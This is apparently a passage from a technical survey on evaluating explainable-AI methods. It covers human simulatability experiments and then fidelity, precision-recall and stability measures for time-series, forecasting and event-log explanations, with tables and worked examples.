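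In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants who were given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The simulation error is the gap between the guess and the model's prediction, so a guess of \$1.0 million for a prediction of \$1.2 million has an error of \$200,000. The average error was lowest for the two-feature model with visible coefficients. It was highest for the eight-feature model with visible coefficients, so showing people that model's coefficients made it harder to predict than hiding them.

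Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better to follow the model exactly. Those who saw the simple, transparent version followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature version with hidden coefficients.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it adds \$350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see that coefficient corrected the error less than those who could not.

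A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth dropped the guessing step, in case people's guesses about the model had anchored them. The difference returned, but disappeared again when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information and drew attention away from the apartment. The transparent two-feature model would have scored higher on simulatability, even though it made people worse at catching a large mistake.

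### Isolating the effect of an explanation

These experiments compared whole models. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to measure what an explanation adds. Their forward simulation test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with the correct label and the model's prediction.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
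4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The score is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. Someone who gets 10 of 16 right in step 2 and 12 of 16 right in step 4 scores 12.5 percentage points.

Participants see no explanations while predicting, so they have to learn something general from the explained examples. Explanations are withheld because they can reveal the model's output. LIME's, for example, include the model's predicted probability. Such leakage is also a problem when language models write the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants do see an explanation while predicting, but it is for the original input, and they predict the output for an altered version.

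Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs. Their text model classified about 81% of film reviews correctly, so on a random sample, someone who judged every review correctly would match the model about 81% of the time without knowing anything about it. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions from each class, which lowers that score to 50%. Always answering "positive" also scores 50%, as does always answering "no change" in the counterfactual test, where half of the alterations changed the model's prediction. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few cases would look better than it is.

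The experiment used film reviews and a table of census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. It compared five methods:

- LIME.
- Anchor, which gives a rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the prediction almost always stays the same.
- Prototype, a classifier that labels each input according to the most similar stored example and shows that example.
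- Decision boundary, which shows a series of small edits that ends with a different prediction.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

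| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1 points) and Prototype in counterfactual tests (1.0 to 18.1 points).

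Even these two results may be due to chance. The table contains 20 comparisons, so at the 5% level about one should come out significant even if no explanation had any effect. Neither result would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods failed. The experiment would have needed roughly seven times as many responses for Prototype's gain of 3.7 points on text to be significant.

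One pair of reviews shows how an explanation can help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. In the altered version, "bothers" replaced "sucks" and there were some other changes, but "funny moment" remained. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one, which suggested the prediction would stay positive, and it did. The number of correct answers rose from three of six to five of six with LIME or Prototype explanations.

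Another review began "A bittersweet film", and the model classified it as positive. The prediction became negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. Anchor's explanation was that the presence of "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive prediction, which did not cover what would happen without the word. LIME gave tiny weights to all five words in its explanation, so it did not suggest that changing them would matter. After seeing explanations, participants gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

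### Ratings and measured benefit

Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed "why the system thought what it did", which is much easier than testing what people learn from it. The methods people rated highest did not always help them most. Composite was among the highest-rated methods for both kinds of data, but it did not clearly help participants predict the model. Prototype had the lowest rating on tabular data, 4.20, although it had the largest gain in counterfactual tests.

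They also checked whether participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer the related counterfactual question correctly. A rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. There could be a modest relationship, but the ratings could not replace the counterfactual questions.

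*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a similar mismatch, and its results also count against simulation tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One group predicted the AI's decision, and another made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations were either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

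People who predicted the AI's decision preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals more, while people who made the decision themselves preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients more. But the people making the decision caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision may hardly look at it.

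### Editing an input to change the prediction

A participant may learn something true about a model without being able to predict its outputs. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues argued in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) that prediction is too hard after only a few examples, because it requires weighing all the influences on the output together. They added a task in which participants edit an input to lower the model's confidence in its prediction. This task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation.

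The models distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people can do with only about 60% accuracy. During training, participants could edit a review and see how the prediction and the highlighted words changed. After every two training reviews, they took a test on a new review shown without explanations, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

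No explanation clearly improved people's predictions. Participants who had seen the coefficients of a logistic regression predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. In the editing task, however, participants who had seen the coefficients lowered the model's confidence on test reviews by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the others.

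The second model was BERT, a neural language model fine-tuned for the task. Seeing the weights and most influential words of a global surrogate, a linear model trained to imitate BERT, helped participants edit reviews to mislead BERT. LIME and integrated gradients did not help. The surrogate applies the same weights to every review, so people can reuse what they learn from one review on the next, whereas an explanation of a single prediction may be accurate but not apply to other reviews.

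### Heatmaps and image classifiers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for the largest of these tests on attributions. They objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so practice could affect the second score. They therefore put different people in each condition. Practice would normally raise the second score, though, so it would explain the gains better than the lack of them.

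In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most conditions, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps, with the five examples still available so that memory mattered less. A method's score is the accuracy of participants who studied its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of those who saw none. For example, people who studied Grad-CAM heatmaps of huskies and wolves averaged 82.5% over the three rounds and people without heatmaps 61.6%, so Grad-CAM scored 1.34.

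The first of three tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses. One group in each task saw heatmaps of visually striking regions, made without the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

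| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of the model for huskies and wolves. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

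Gradients were among the worst methods on the first task and among the best on the second. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the model uses. Gradient heatmaps break a large area such as a snowy background into scattered dots, but they can pick out a leaf's veins. Grad-CAM's coarse patches are better at showing large areas and worse at showing fine details.

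They attribute the fox result to heatmaps showing which regions the model uses but not what it detects there. If the heatmap highlights the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know which ear shape the model classifies as a red fox. To support this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps generally helped less when the regions were more alike. They proposed that heatmaps may stop being useful beyond some level of similarity. Integrated gradients on leaves are a counterexample. Their regions were slightly more alike (0.411) than those of any method on the foxes (at most 0.410), yet they significantly helped participants.

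### Difficulty, audience and cost

Colin and colleagues point out that an explanation can fail a simulatability test because it is wrong or because it is too hard to understand. A complete list of a network's weights, for example, would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to predict the output. A low score therefore does not show which problem the explanation has. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, the deletion score and two other fidelity measures poorly predicted whether a heatmap helped people.

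The task also affects which explanations work best. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports experiments on artificial models in which stable explanations worked best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, faithful explanations and simpler ones with fewer features worked equally well without time pressure, but the simpler ones worked better under it.

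The results apply most directly to people like the participants. Hase and Bansal required a background in computing or statistics because some of their explanations used probabilities. Colin and colleagues recruited members of the public, who had five to eight minutes. They note that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best one for an expert.

They put the cost of testing one method on one task at about \$50, with 30 participants. That is affordable for comparing six finished methods, but a developer who wants to try hundreds of settings needs something faster. This is partly why *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used a language model in place of the participants.

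## First adaptations to time series, forecasts and event logs, 2019 to 2021

Film reviews and photographs suit tests with human participants because people already understand them, but few people can say which part of a raw sensor recording ought to matter. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, noted that even domain experts find raw time series hard to interpret, so inspecting a heatmap drawn over one is not a workable check. They and others adapted the removal tests that researchers had developed for images, which could not be applied to time series unchanged.

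Image tests often remove a pixel by setting it to zero, but in a time series, zero can be a meaningful reading. If a machine's power consumption drops to zero when it breaks down, writing zeros into a normal recording gives the model evidence of a breakdown instead of taking evidence away.

Neighbouring readings also depend on one another. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, imagine a model that recommends selling a security just after its price peaks. The model needs three consecutive prices to detect a peak, so no single price explains the recommendation, and changing one price can create or remove a peak.

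Many recordings also track several variables at once, such as a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure. Each reading then belongs to both a time step and a variable, and an explanation can identify the right time step but the wrong variable, or the reverse.

### Changing single points and short stretches

Schlegel and colleagues worked with series of one variable. They altered every point whose attribution was above the 90th percentile for its series, which is roughly the top tenth. Two of their tests change these points one at a time, either to zero or to the "inverse", meaning the maximum minus the reading. The other two change a short stretch that starts at each of these points, either by reversing its order or by replacing all of it with its mean. For example, suppose the third point of the series below has the highest attribution and a stretch is three points long:

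| Test | Series |
|---|---|
| Original | 2, 4, **8**, 6, 1, 9 |
| Zero | 2, 4, **0**, 6, 1, 9 |
| Inverse | 2, 4, **1**, 6, 1, 9 |
| Reversed stretch | 2, 4, **1, 6, 8**, 9 |
| Mean of stretch | 2, 4, **5, 5, 5**, 9 |

As a random control, they made the same changes at the same number of randomly chosen points.

The ten datasets included engine noise, pedestrian counts, earthquake records and heartbeats. Schlegel and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a recurrent network on each, and added a larger ResNet where the paper that introduced the dataset had supplied one. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, normalised against the accuracy on unaltered series. Each cell lists, in order, the results for zero, inverse, reversed stretch and mean of stretch.

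| Ranking used | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25 / 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.40 / 0.31 / 0.38 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.30 / 0.29 / 0.35 |
| LRP | 0.44 / 0.39 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.34 |
| Gradients | 0.24 / 0.45 / 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.29 / 0.42 / 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
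| LIME | 0.16 / 0.32 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.21 / 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Random control | 0.17 / 0.45 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.21 / 0.07 / 0.04 |

On the convolutional network, inverting random points caused a loss of 0.45. Inverting the points that gradients or DeepLIFT ranked highest caused the same loss, and inverting those that LRP ranked highest caused a smaller one. Without the random control, a loss of 0.45 would have looked like strong evidence for the explanations. Inversion may cause such large losses because it can create readings that the series never contains. In a series that runs from −2 to 3, for example, a reading of −2 becomes 5.

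Replacing a stretch with its mean separated the explanations from the control much better. This removes the local shape of the series but keeps its level, and at random positions the drop was at most 0.10. If anything, the control was demanding, because stretches with random starting points overlap less than stretches that start at neighbouring points, and so alter more of the series.

Schlegel and colleagues concluded that SHAP worked on all three kinds of network, while the other methods depended on the architecture. The results for averaged stretches support this, since SHAP clearly beat the control each time. LIME did worst overall, which they attributed to the large number of time points. DeepLIFT's scores on the recurrent network look like a technical failure. Even random changes gave scores of up to 0.23 on that network, so DeepLIFT's four scores of exactly zero suggest that the test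 left the series unaltered. That would happen if all the attributions were equal, because no point would then be above the 90th percentile.

### Synthetic series with known signals

A random control can show that an explanation is better than chance, but not whether it found the right readings. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated artificial series so that they would know where the signal was. Each series has 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 readings. They filled it with noise from one of seven random processes, such as a noisy sine wave or a sequence in which each value depends on the one before. They then chose a set of readings as the ground-truth mask and, in most of the datasets, added 1 to those readings for one class and subtracted 1 for the other.

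Combining ten mask layouts with seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets. In some layouts the signal fills a box in the middle of the series, and in others the box's position varies between series. "Rare time" layouts put the signal in most variables for a few time steps, and "rare feature" layouts put it in a few variables for most of the series. The larger boxes cover more than 35% of the readings, and the rare layouts cover less than 5%.

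Ismail and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to four kinds of network: an LSTM (a standard recurrent network), an LSTM that can also attend to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network, and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%.

They made two changes to the usual removal test. Because they had generated the noise themselves, they could replace a removed reading with noise from the same process, so that the altered series still resembled the training data. They also removed features by their share of the total attribution instead of by number. Attributions often fall steeply with rank, so ten features can hold nearly all of the total under one method and very little under another. Removing 75% of the total means removing two features if the attributions are 50, 25, 13, 7 and 5, but about four if there are five attributions of 20.

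Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, compared three ways of removing pixels from images of handwritten digits. They replaced the pixels with the black background, which is what uninformative pixels look like in these images, with the mean pixel value, or with the mean followed by retraining, as in ROAR. Neither of the last two methods reproduced the accuracy curve obtained with the black background. Ismail and colleagues argued that removal tests may be unreliable unless the evaluator knows what uninformative features look like, which is rare outside synthetic data.

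### Weighted precision and recall

With a ground-truth mask, an evaluator can count how many of the top-ranked readings carry signal (precision) and how many of the readings that carry signal are top-ranked (recall). Ismail and colleagues weighted both by the attributions $R$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{\text{TP}} R}{\sum_{\text{TP}} R + \sum_{\text{FP}} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{TP}} R}{\sum_{\text{TP}} R + \sum_{\text{FN}} R}.$$

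Here TP is the signal readings that the test removes, FP is the noise readings it removes, and FN is the signal readings it leaves in place. They computed both measures at each level of removal and took the areas under the resulting curves.

Suppose three signal readings have attributions of 6, 1 and 1, and two noise readings have 3 and 1. Removing 75% of the total attribution takes out the readings with 6 and 3. Weighted precision is $6/9 = 0.67$ and weighted recall is $6/8 = 0.75$, although the removed readings include only one of the three signal readings. Weighted recall can be high even when most signal readings are missed, because each missed reading counts only as much as its attribution. An explanation that puts all its attribution on a single signal reading has a recall of 1.

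The mask also marks where the signal is in the data, which may differ from what the network uses. In the version with independent noise, averaging three signal readings classifies about 96% of series correctly, and a larger box contains more than 875 such readings. A network could therefore ignore nearly all of the box and still pass the 95% threshold, and a faithful explanation of it would have low recall if all readings counted equally. Ismail and colleagues acknowledged that a model may not need all the informative features. Low precision is stronger evidence of a poor explanation, because noise readings contain no information about the class, although an overfitted network may still respond to them.

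### Steep drops with the wrong features

The architecture affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. On the plain LSTM, the accuracy curves for real explanations were almost the same as those for random importance. In the 2021 experiments on the same benchmark, the precision of all six methods tested was 0.08 to 0.11 below the random control on the plain LSTM and 0.09 to 0.26 above it on the temporal convolutional network. LSTM attributions tend to fade for early time steps, so they miss signals that come early in the series.

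In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not mean that a method had found the right readings. The table shows results for the temporal convolutional network on two of the layouts. A lower area under the accuracy curve means a faster fall, and a higher area under the precision-recall curve means a better match with the mask. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT.

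| Method | Middle box, accuracy area | Middle box, precision-recall area | Moving box, accuracy area | Moving box, precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 64.90 | 0.331 | 95.35 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 68.30 | 0.344 | 94.05 | 0.288 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.00 | 0.294 | 92.90 | 0.241 |
| Gradients with rescaling | 62.20 | 0.399 | 84.00 | 0.335 |

Excluding the last row, the two measures ranked the methods for the middle box in opposite orders. SmoothGrad had the fastest fall and the worst match, and DeepSHAP had the slowest fall and the best match.

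Part of the reason is that the methods usually found the right time steps but gave high attributions to nearly all the variables within them, whether or not those variables carried signal. Along the variable axis, recall was therefore very high and precision very low. Removing every variable at an informative time step necessarily removes the signal too, so accuracy falls even though much of what the explanation highlighted was noise.

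The problem seems to come from combining the two axes. When Ismail and colleagues treated the same data as an image and gave it to an ordinary convolutional network, the heatmaps highlighted the right readings. They also rearranged 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits as one variable with 784 time steps, as two variables with 392, and as 28 variables with 28. The temporal convolutional network's heatmaps were clear for the single variable but hard to interpret for the other two arrangements. Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical cause open and warned against simply treating time series as images, because this often makes the model less accurate.

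### Two-step rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and variables separately. It starts with the attributions $R(X)$ from any existing method. It sets all variables at time step $t$ to zero, computes the attributions again and adds up the changes over the whole map:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum_{i,s} \left| R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(\bar{X}) \right|,$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the altered series and $i$ and $s$ run over its variables and time steps. For the time steps with high scores, it then masks one variable at a time and computes $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$ in the same way. The final attribution of a reading is the product $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}} \times \Delta_t^{\text{time}}$. A noise variable at an informative time step now gets a low value as long as masking it barely changes the attributions.

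Rescaling improved the gradient method on every measure in the table. It also made most other methods' heatmaps clearer, but not those of SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both add random noise. The gains were moderate, with the precision-recall area for the middle box rising from 0.331 to 0.399.

Rescaling takes considerable computation. With 50 variables and 50 time steps, examining the variables at the top 10% of time steps requires about 300 attribution maps for one explanation. A faster version scores all time steps and all variables independently and requires 100. Both versions set readings to zero, which is harmless when the data are noise centred on zero but brings back the original difficulty on real recordings where zero is a meaningful value.

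### Mask information and entropy

Crabbé and van der Schaar wanted explanations of time series to be short and easy to read as well as accurate. Their method, Dynamask, gives every reading a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the reading matters. It blurs each reading towards the same variable's values at neighbouring times, with more blurring for lower coefficients. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the prediction changes as little as possible while only a chosen fraction of them are close to 1. Blurring avoids replacing readings with zeros and takes account of the context around each reading.

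They scored the result with two formulas adapted from information theory. For a set $A$ of readings,

$$I(A) = -\sum_{A} \ln(1 - m), \qquad S(A) = -\sum_{A} \bigl[m \ln m + (1 - m)\ln(1 - m)\bigr].$$

The mask information $I$ is high when many coefficients are close to 1. The mask entropy $S$ is high when many are close to 0.5, which leaves it unclear whether those readings matter. If three of ten readings have a coefficient of 0.9 and the other seven have 0, the information is 6.9 and the entropy is 0.98. If all ten have a coefficient of 0.5, the information is also 6.9, but the entropy is 6.93. Mask entropy falls as each coefficient moves closer to 0 or 1, so a mask of all ones would have an entropy of zero. The entropy that Bhatt and colleagues used for attributions falls instead as the attribution concentrates on fewer features.

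Crabbé and van der Schaar rescaled other methods' attributions to range from 0 to 1 so that they could compare them. They tested all the methods on a formula that adds up the squares of 5 out of 50 variables during 26 of 50 time steps, so 130 readings are relevant. They calculated information and entropy over only those readings, and averaged precision and recall over all possible thresholds for counting a coefficient as high.

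| Method | Precision | Recall | Information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 | 252 | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 9 | 11.0 |
| Permutation | 1.00 | 0.16 | 13 | 12.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 8 | 11.1 |
| Shapley sampling | 1.00 | 0.14 | 9 | 11.0 |

The test favours masks over attributions, so Dynamask may not be as far ahead as it seems. Recall averaged over all thresholds equals the average coefficient of the relevant readings. Suppose three relevant readings of 1, 2 and 3 contribute their squares, 1, 4 and 9. Occlusion with a replacement value of zero returns exactly these contributions. They are rescaled to 0.11, 0.44 and 1, which gives a recall of 0.52, whereas a mask of three ones would score 1. The low recall of occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley sampling may therefore only reflect that some relevant readings contributed much less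 than others. The information and entropy measures also penalise such differences.

A second experiment supports this interpretation. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a recurrent network on series in which exactly one of three variables mattered at each time step. Dynamask's information score was about 45 times that of integrated gradients, but the two methods ranked the readings almost equally well. The probability of ranking a relevant reading above an irrelevant one was 0.93 for Dynamask and 0.91 for integrated gradients. The methods differed mainly in the cutoff needed to separate relevant readings from irrelevant ones. Integrated gradients gave 87% of readings a rescaled value above 0.5, while Dynamask gave 32%, close to the one third that were relevant.

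The rescaling also causes a problem when attributions can be negative. It turns −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 0.5 and 1, so a reading with no effect gets the most ambiguous value possible unless the evaluator takes absolute values first.

For real data, Crabbé and van der Schaar used intensive-care records with 31 variables over 48 hours. They replaced the readings each explainer ranked highest with each variable's average over time, then measured how much the predicted risk of death changed. Dynamask's rankings produced the largest change, though few predictions switched class. For this test, they had fitted Dynamask's masks to maximise the change in the prediction, which gave it an advantage like that of explainers that minimise infidelity directly.

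### Measures for forecasts

A forecasting model returns quantities instead of classes, so there is no class probability to track and no accuracy to lose. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted two classification measures. Their area over the perturbation curve for regression, AOPCR, is the average change in the forecast $f_\tau$ for time $\tau$ as the top $K$ readings are removed one after another:

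$$\text{AOPCR}_\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(f_\tau(X) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_\tau(X_{\setminus 1:k})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

$X_{\setminus 1:k}$ is the input without its top $k$ readings. If a forecast of 0.50 falls to 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40 as the top three readings are removed one at a time, the score is $(0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10)/3 = 0.077$.

The ablation percentage threshold, APT, is the smallest share of readings whose removal, in order of importance, moves the forecast by a set percentage $\alpha$:

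$$\text{APT}_{\tau,\alpha} = \min\left\{\frac{k}{n} : f_\tau(X_{\setminus 1:k}) < (1 - \alpha)\, f_\tau(X)\right\},$$

where $n$ is the number of readings. This is the version for readings that push the forecast up, and the version for readings that push it down uses $(1 + \alpha)$ and the opposite inequality. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and a forecast of 200 sales, the evaluator removes readings until the forecast drops below 180. If that takes 24 of 300 readings, the APT is 8%. Lower is better, and a case that never reaches the threshold scores 100%. Because the threshold is relative, a forecast close to zero can cross it after a trivial change.

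Ozyegen and colleagues rejected zero as a replacement value and noted that added noise can create peaks and slopes, which often matter to a forecast. They instead replaced each removed reading with a random value of the same variable from the data and averaged over many draws. Each replacement is plausible on its own, but the combination may not be. In their sales data, for example, a draw could mark a shop as closed on a day with hundreds of customers.

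The experiments used hourly electricity consumption and the daily sales of Rossmann drugstores, with three models: a simple feedforward network, an LSTM and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They compared SHAP with omission, which replaces a reading with its variable's mean and scores the reading by how much the forecast changes. The mean can be global (over the whole series) or local (over the window the model sees). The results below are for the electricity data and readings that push the forecast up, with $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 10\%$. Each cell gives AOPCR, then APT.

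| Ranking used | Feedforward network | LSTM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | −0.0005 / 99% | 0.000 / 52% | 0.000 / 73% |
| Omission, global mean | 0.0026 / 88% | 0.086 / 13.0% | 0.063 / 48% |
| Omission, local mean | 0.0024 / 90% | 0.069 / 13.2% | 0.049 / 52% |
| SHAP | 0.0006 / 64% | 0.114 / 14.1% | 0.071 / 35% |

SHAP was best on both measures for the boosted trees. On the LSTM, it had the best AOPCR but the worst APT of the three real methods, and on the feedforward network the reverse was true. An electricity window contains 1,008 readings (168 hours of six inputs), so AOPCR tests only the top 1%, while APT often goes much further down the ranking. Ozyegen and colleagues recommended AOPCR for judging a fixed number of top features and APT for judging the explanation more generally.

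The feedforward network was also by far the least accurate of the three models. Removing the top ten electricity readings under any ranking hardly changed its forecast. A low score may mean that no small group of readings matters much to the model, in which case even a perfect explanation would score badly.

### Stability on event logs

An event log records the steps in a case, such as a patient's registration, blood test, treatment and discharge. A model can use the steps completed so far to predict the outcome of the case, such as whether the patient will return to the emergency room. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested LIME and SHAP on gradient-boosted tree models, using three logs that covered 220 production orders, 782 sepsis patients and 4,685 loan applications.

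To measure whether repeated runs give the same explanation, they borrowed from research on feature selection, in which programs choose the columns of a dataset that are worth using. Researchers there already had indices for whether a program chooses the same columns each time. Velmurugan and colleagues generated $M = 10$ explanations for each case and took the top $k = 10$ features of each. With $d$ features in total, stability by subset is

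$$\phi_{\text{subset}} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i^2}{\frac{k}{d}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the sample variance, over the explanations, of a number that is 1 if feature $i$ is in the top $k$ and 0 if it is not. A feature that is always or never selected has a variance of zero.

The denominator corrects for chance. Suppose two explanations each select two features and have one in common. The two features that appear once have a variance of 0.5 each. With 5 features in total, the score is $1 - 0.2/0.24 = 0.17$, because two random pairs would often overlap. With 100 features, the same overlap is much less likely to occur by chance, and the score is 0.49. Identical selections score 1 and random ones about 0.

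Stability by subset ignores the sizes of the attributions, so Velmurugan and colleagues added stability by weight:

$$\phi_{\text{weight}} = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{|\mu_i|},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of feature $i$'s attribution over the runs. They preferred this to a correlation because a correlation only captures the general trend and misses how far each weight varies.

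The formula is flawed, however, because its result depends on the units of the attributions. If a feature's attribution is 0.1 in one run and 0.3 in another, its variance is 0.01 and its mean 0.2, so it adds 0.05 to the sum. Multiplying every attribution by ten makes the variance a hundred times larger and the mean ten times larger, so the same feature adds 0.5. Scores are therefore not comparable between methods that express attributions on different scales, unless one method's attributions do not vary at all. Features with a mean attribution close to zero can also dominate the sum.

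SHAP's explanations varied little or not at all, and scored 1.00 on both measures for every log. LIME's scores depended on how the researchers had turned the log into a table. They either counted how often each activity occurred or used separate columns for each position in the sequence, which preserves the order but can produce more than 1,600 columns. They also trained either one model for all cases or a separate model for each number of completed steps.

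| Models and columns | Sepsis, by subset | Sepsis, by weight | Loans, by subset | Loans, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, counts | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Separate models, counts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Separate models, positions | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Velmurugan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the number of columns. With more columns, a random sample of altered cases covers the neighbourhood less well, so each run fits a different surrogate.

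SHAP's perfect score probably comes from the version for tree models, which needs no random sampling. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) instead used KernelSHAP, which works on any model but samples at random, and ran it ten times per case on 22 event-log datasets. For a neural network, its score on a similar stability index ranged from 0.23 to 1.0, and it ran out of memory on 12 of the datasets. LIME finished on all 22, but its stability for the neural network tended to fall as cases got longer.

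### Fidelity on event logs

Deleting features makes little sense for these models, because the software for boosted trees fills in missing values automatically. Velmurugan and colleagues changed the values instead. They took the 10% of features that appeared most often across ten explanations of a case. LIME states the range of values that influenced the prediction, such as activity A occurring more than once but fewer than three times. SHAP gives no such range, so they reconstructed one by finding which values of the feature had similar attributions in other cases. They then drew new values at random from outside the range, ten times per case, and computed

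$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x' \in X'}\frac{|Y(x) - Y(x')|}{Y(x)},$$

where $X'$ is the set of altered cases and $Y$ is the probability of the originally predicted class. A change from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25, and higher scores indicate better fidelity.

Most of the averages were between 0.3 and 0.6, with SHAP usually scoring slightly higher. Velmurugan and colleagues called this low to moderate fidelity, but the scores are hard to interpret without a random control. Changing 10% of the features at random might have produced similar numbers, as random changes did when Schlegel and colleagues inverted points. The formula also ignores direction, so a change that makes the model more confident raises the score even if the explanation had marked the feature as supporting the prediction. *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) still listed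 fidelity tests for tabular data among the methods that needed further development.

Some of the models were also inaccurate. One group of sepsis models, trained on positions, classified only 45.8% of test cases correctly. Explanations of such a model can still be faithful, but its outputs may vary almost at random when a feature changes, which would raise the score of any explanation.

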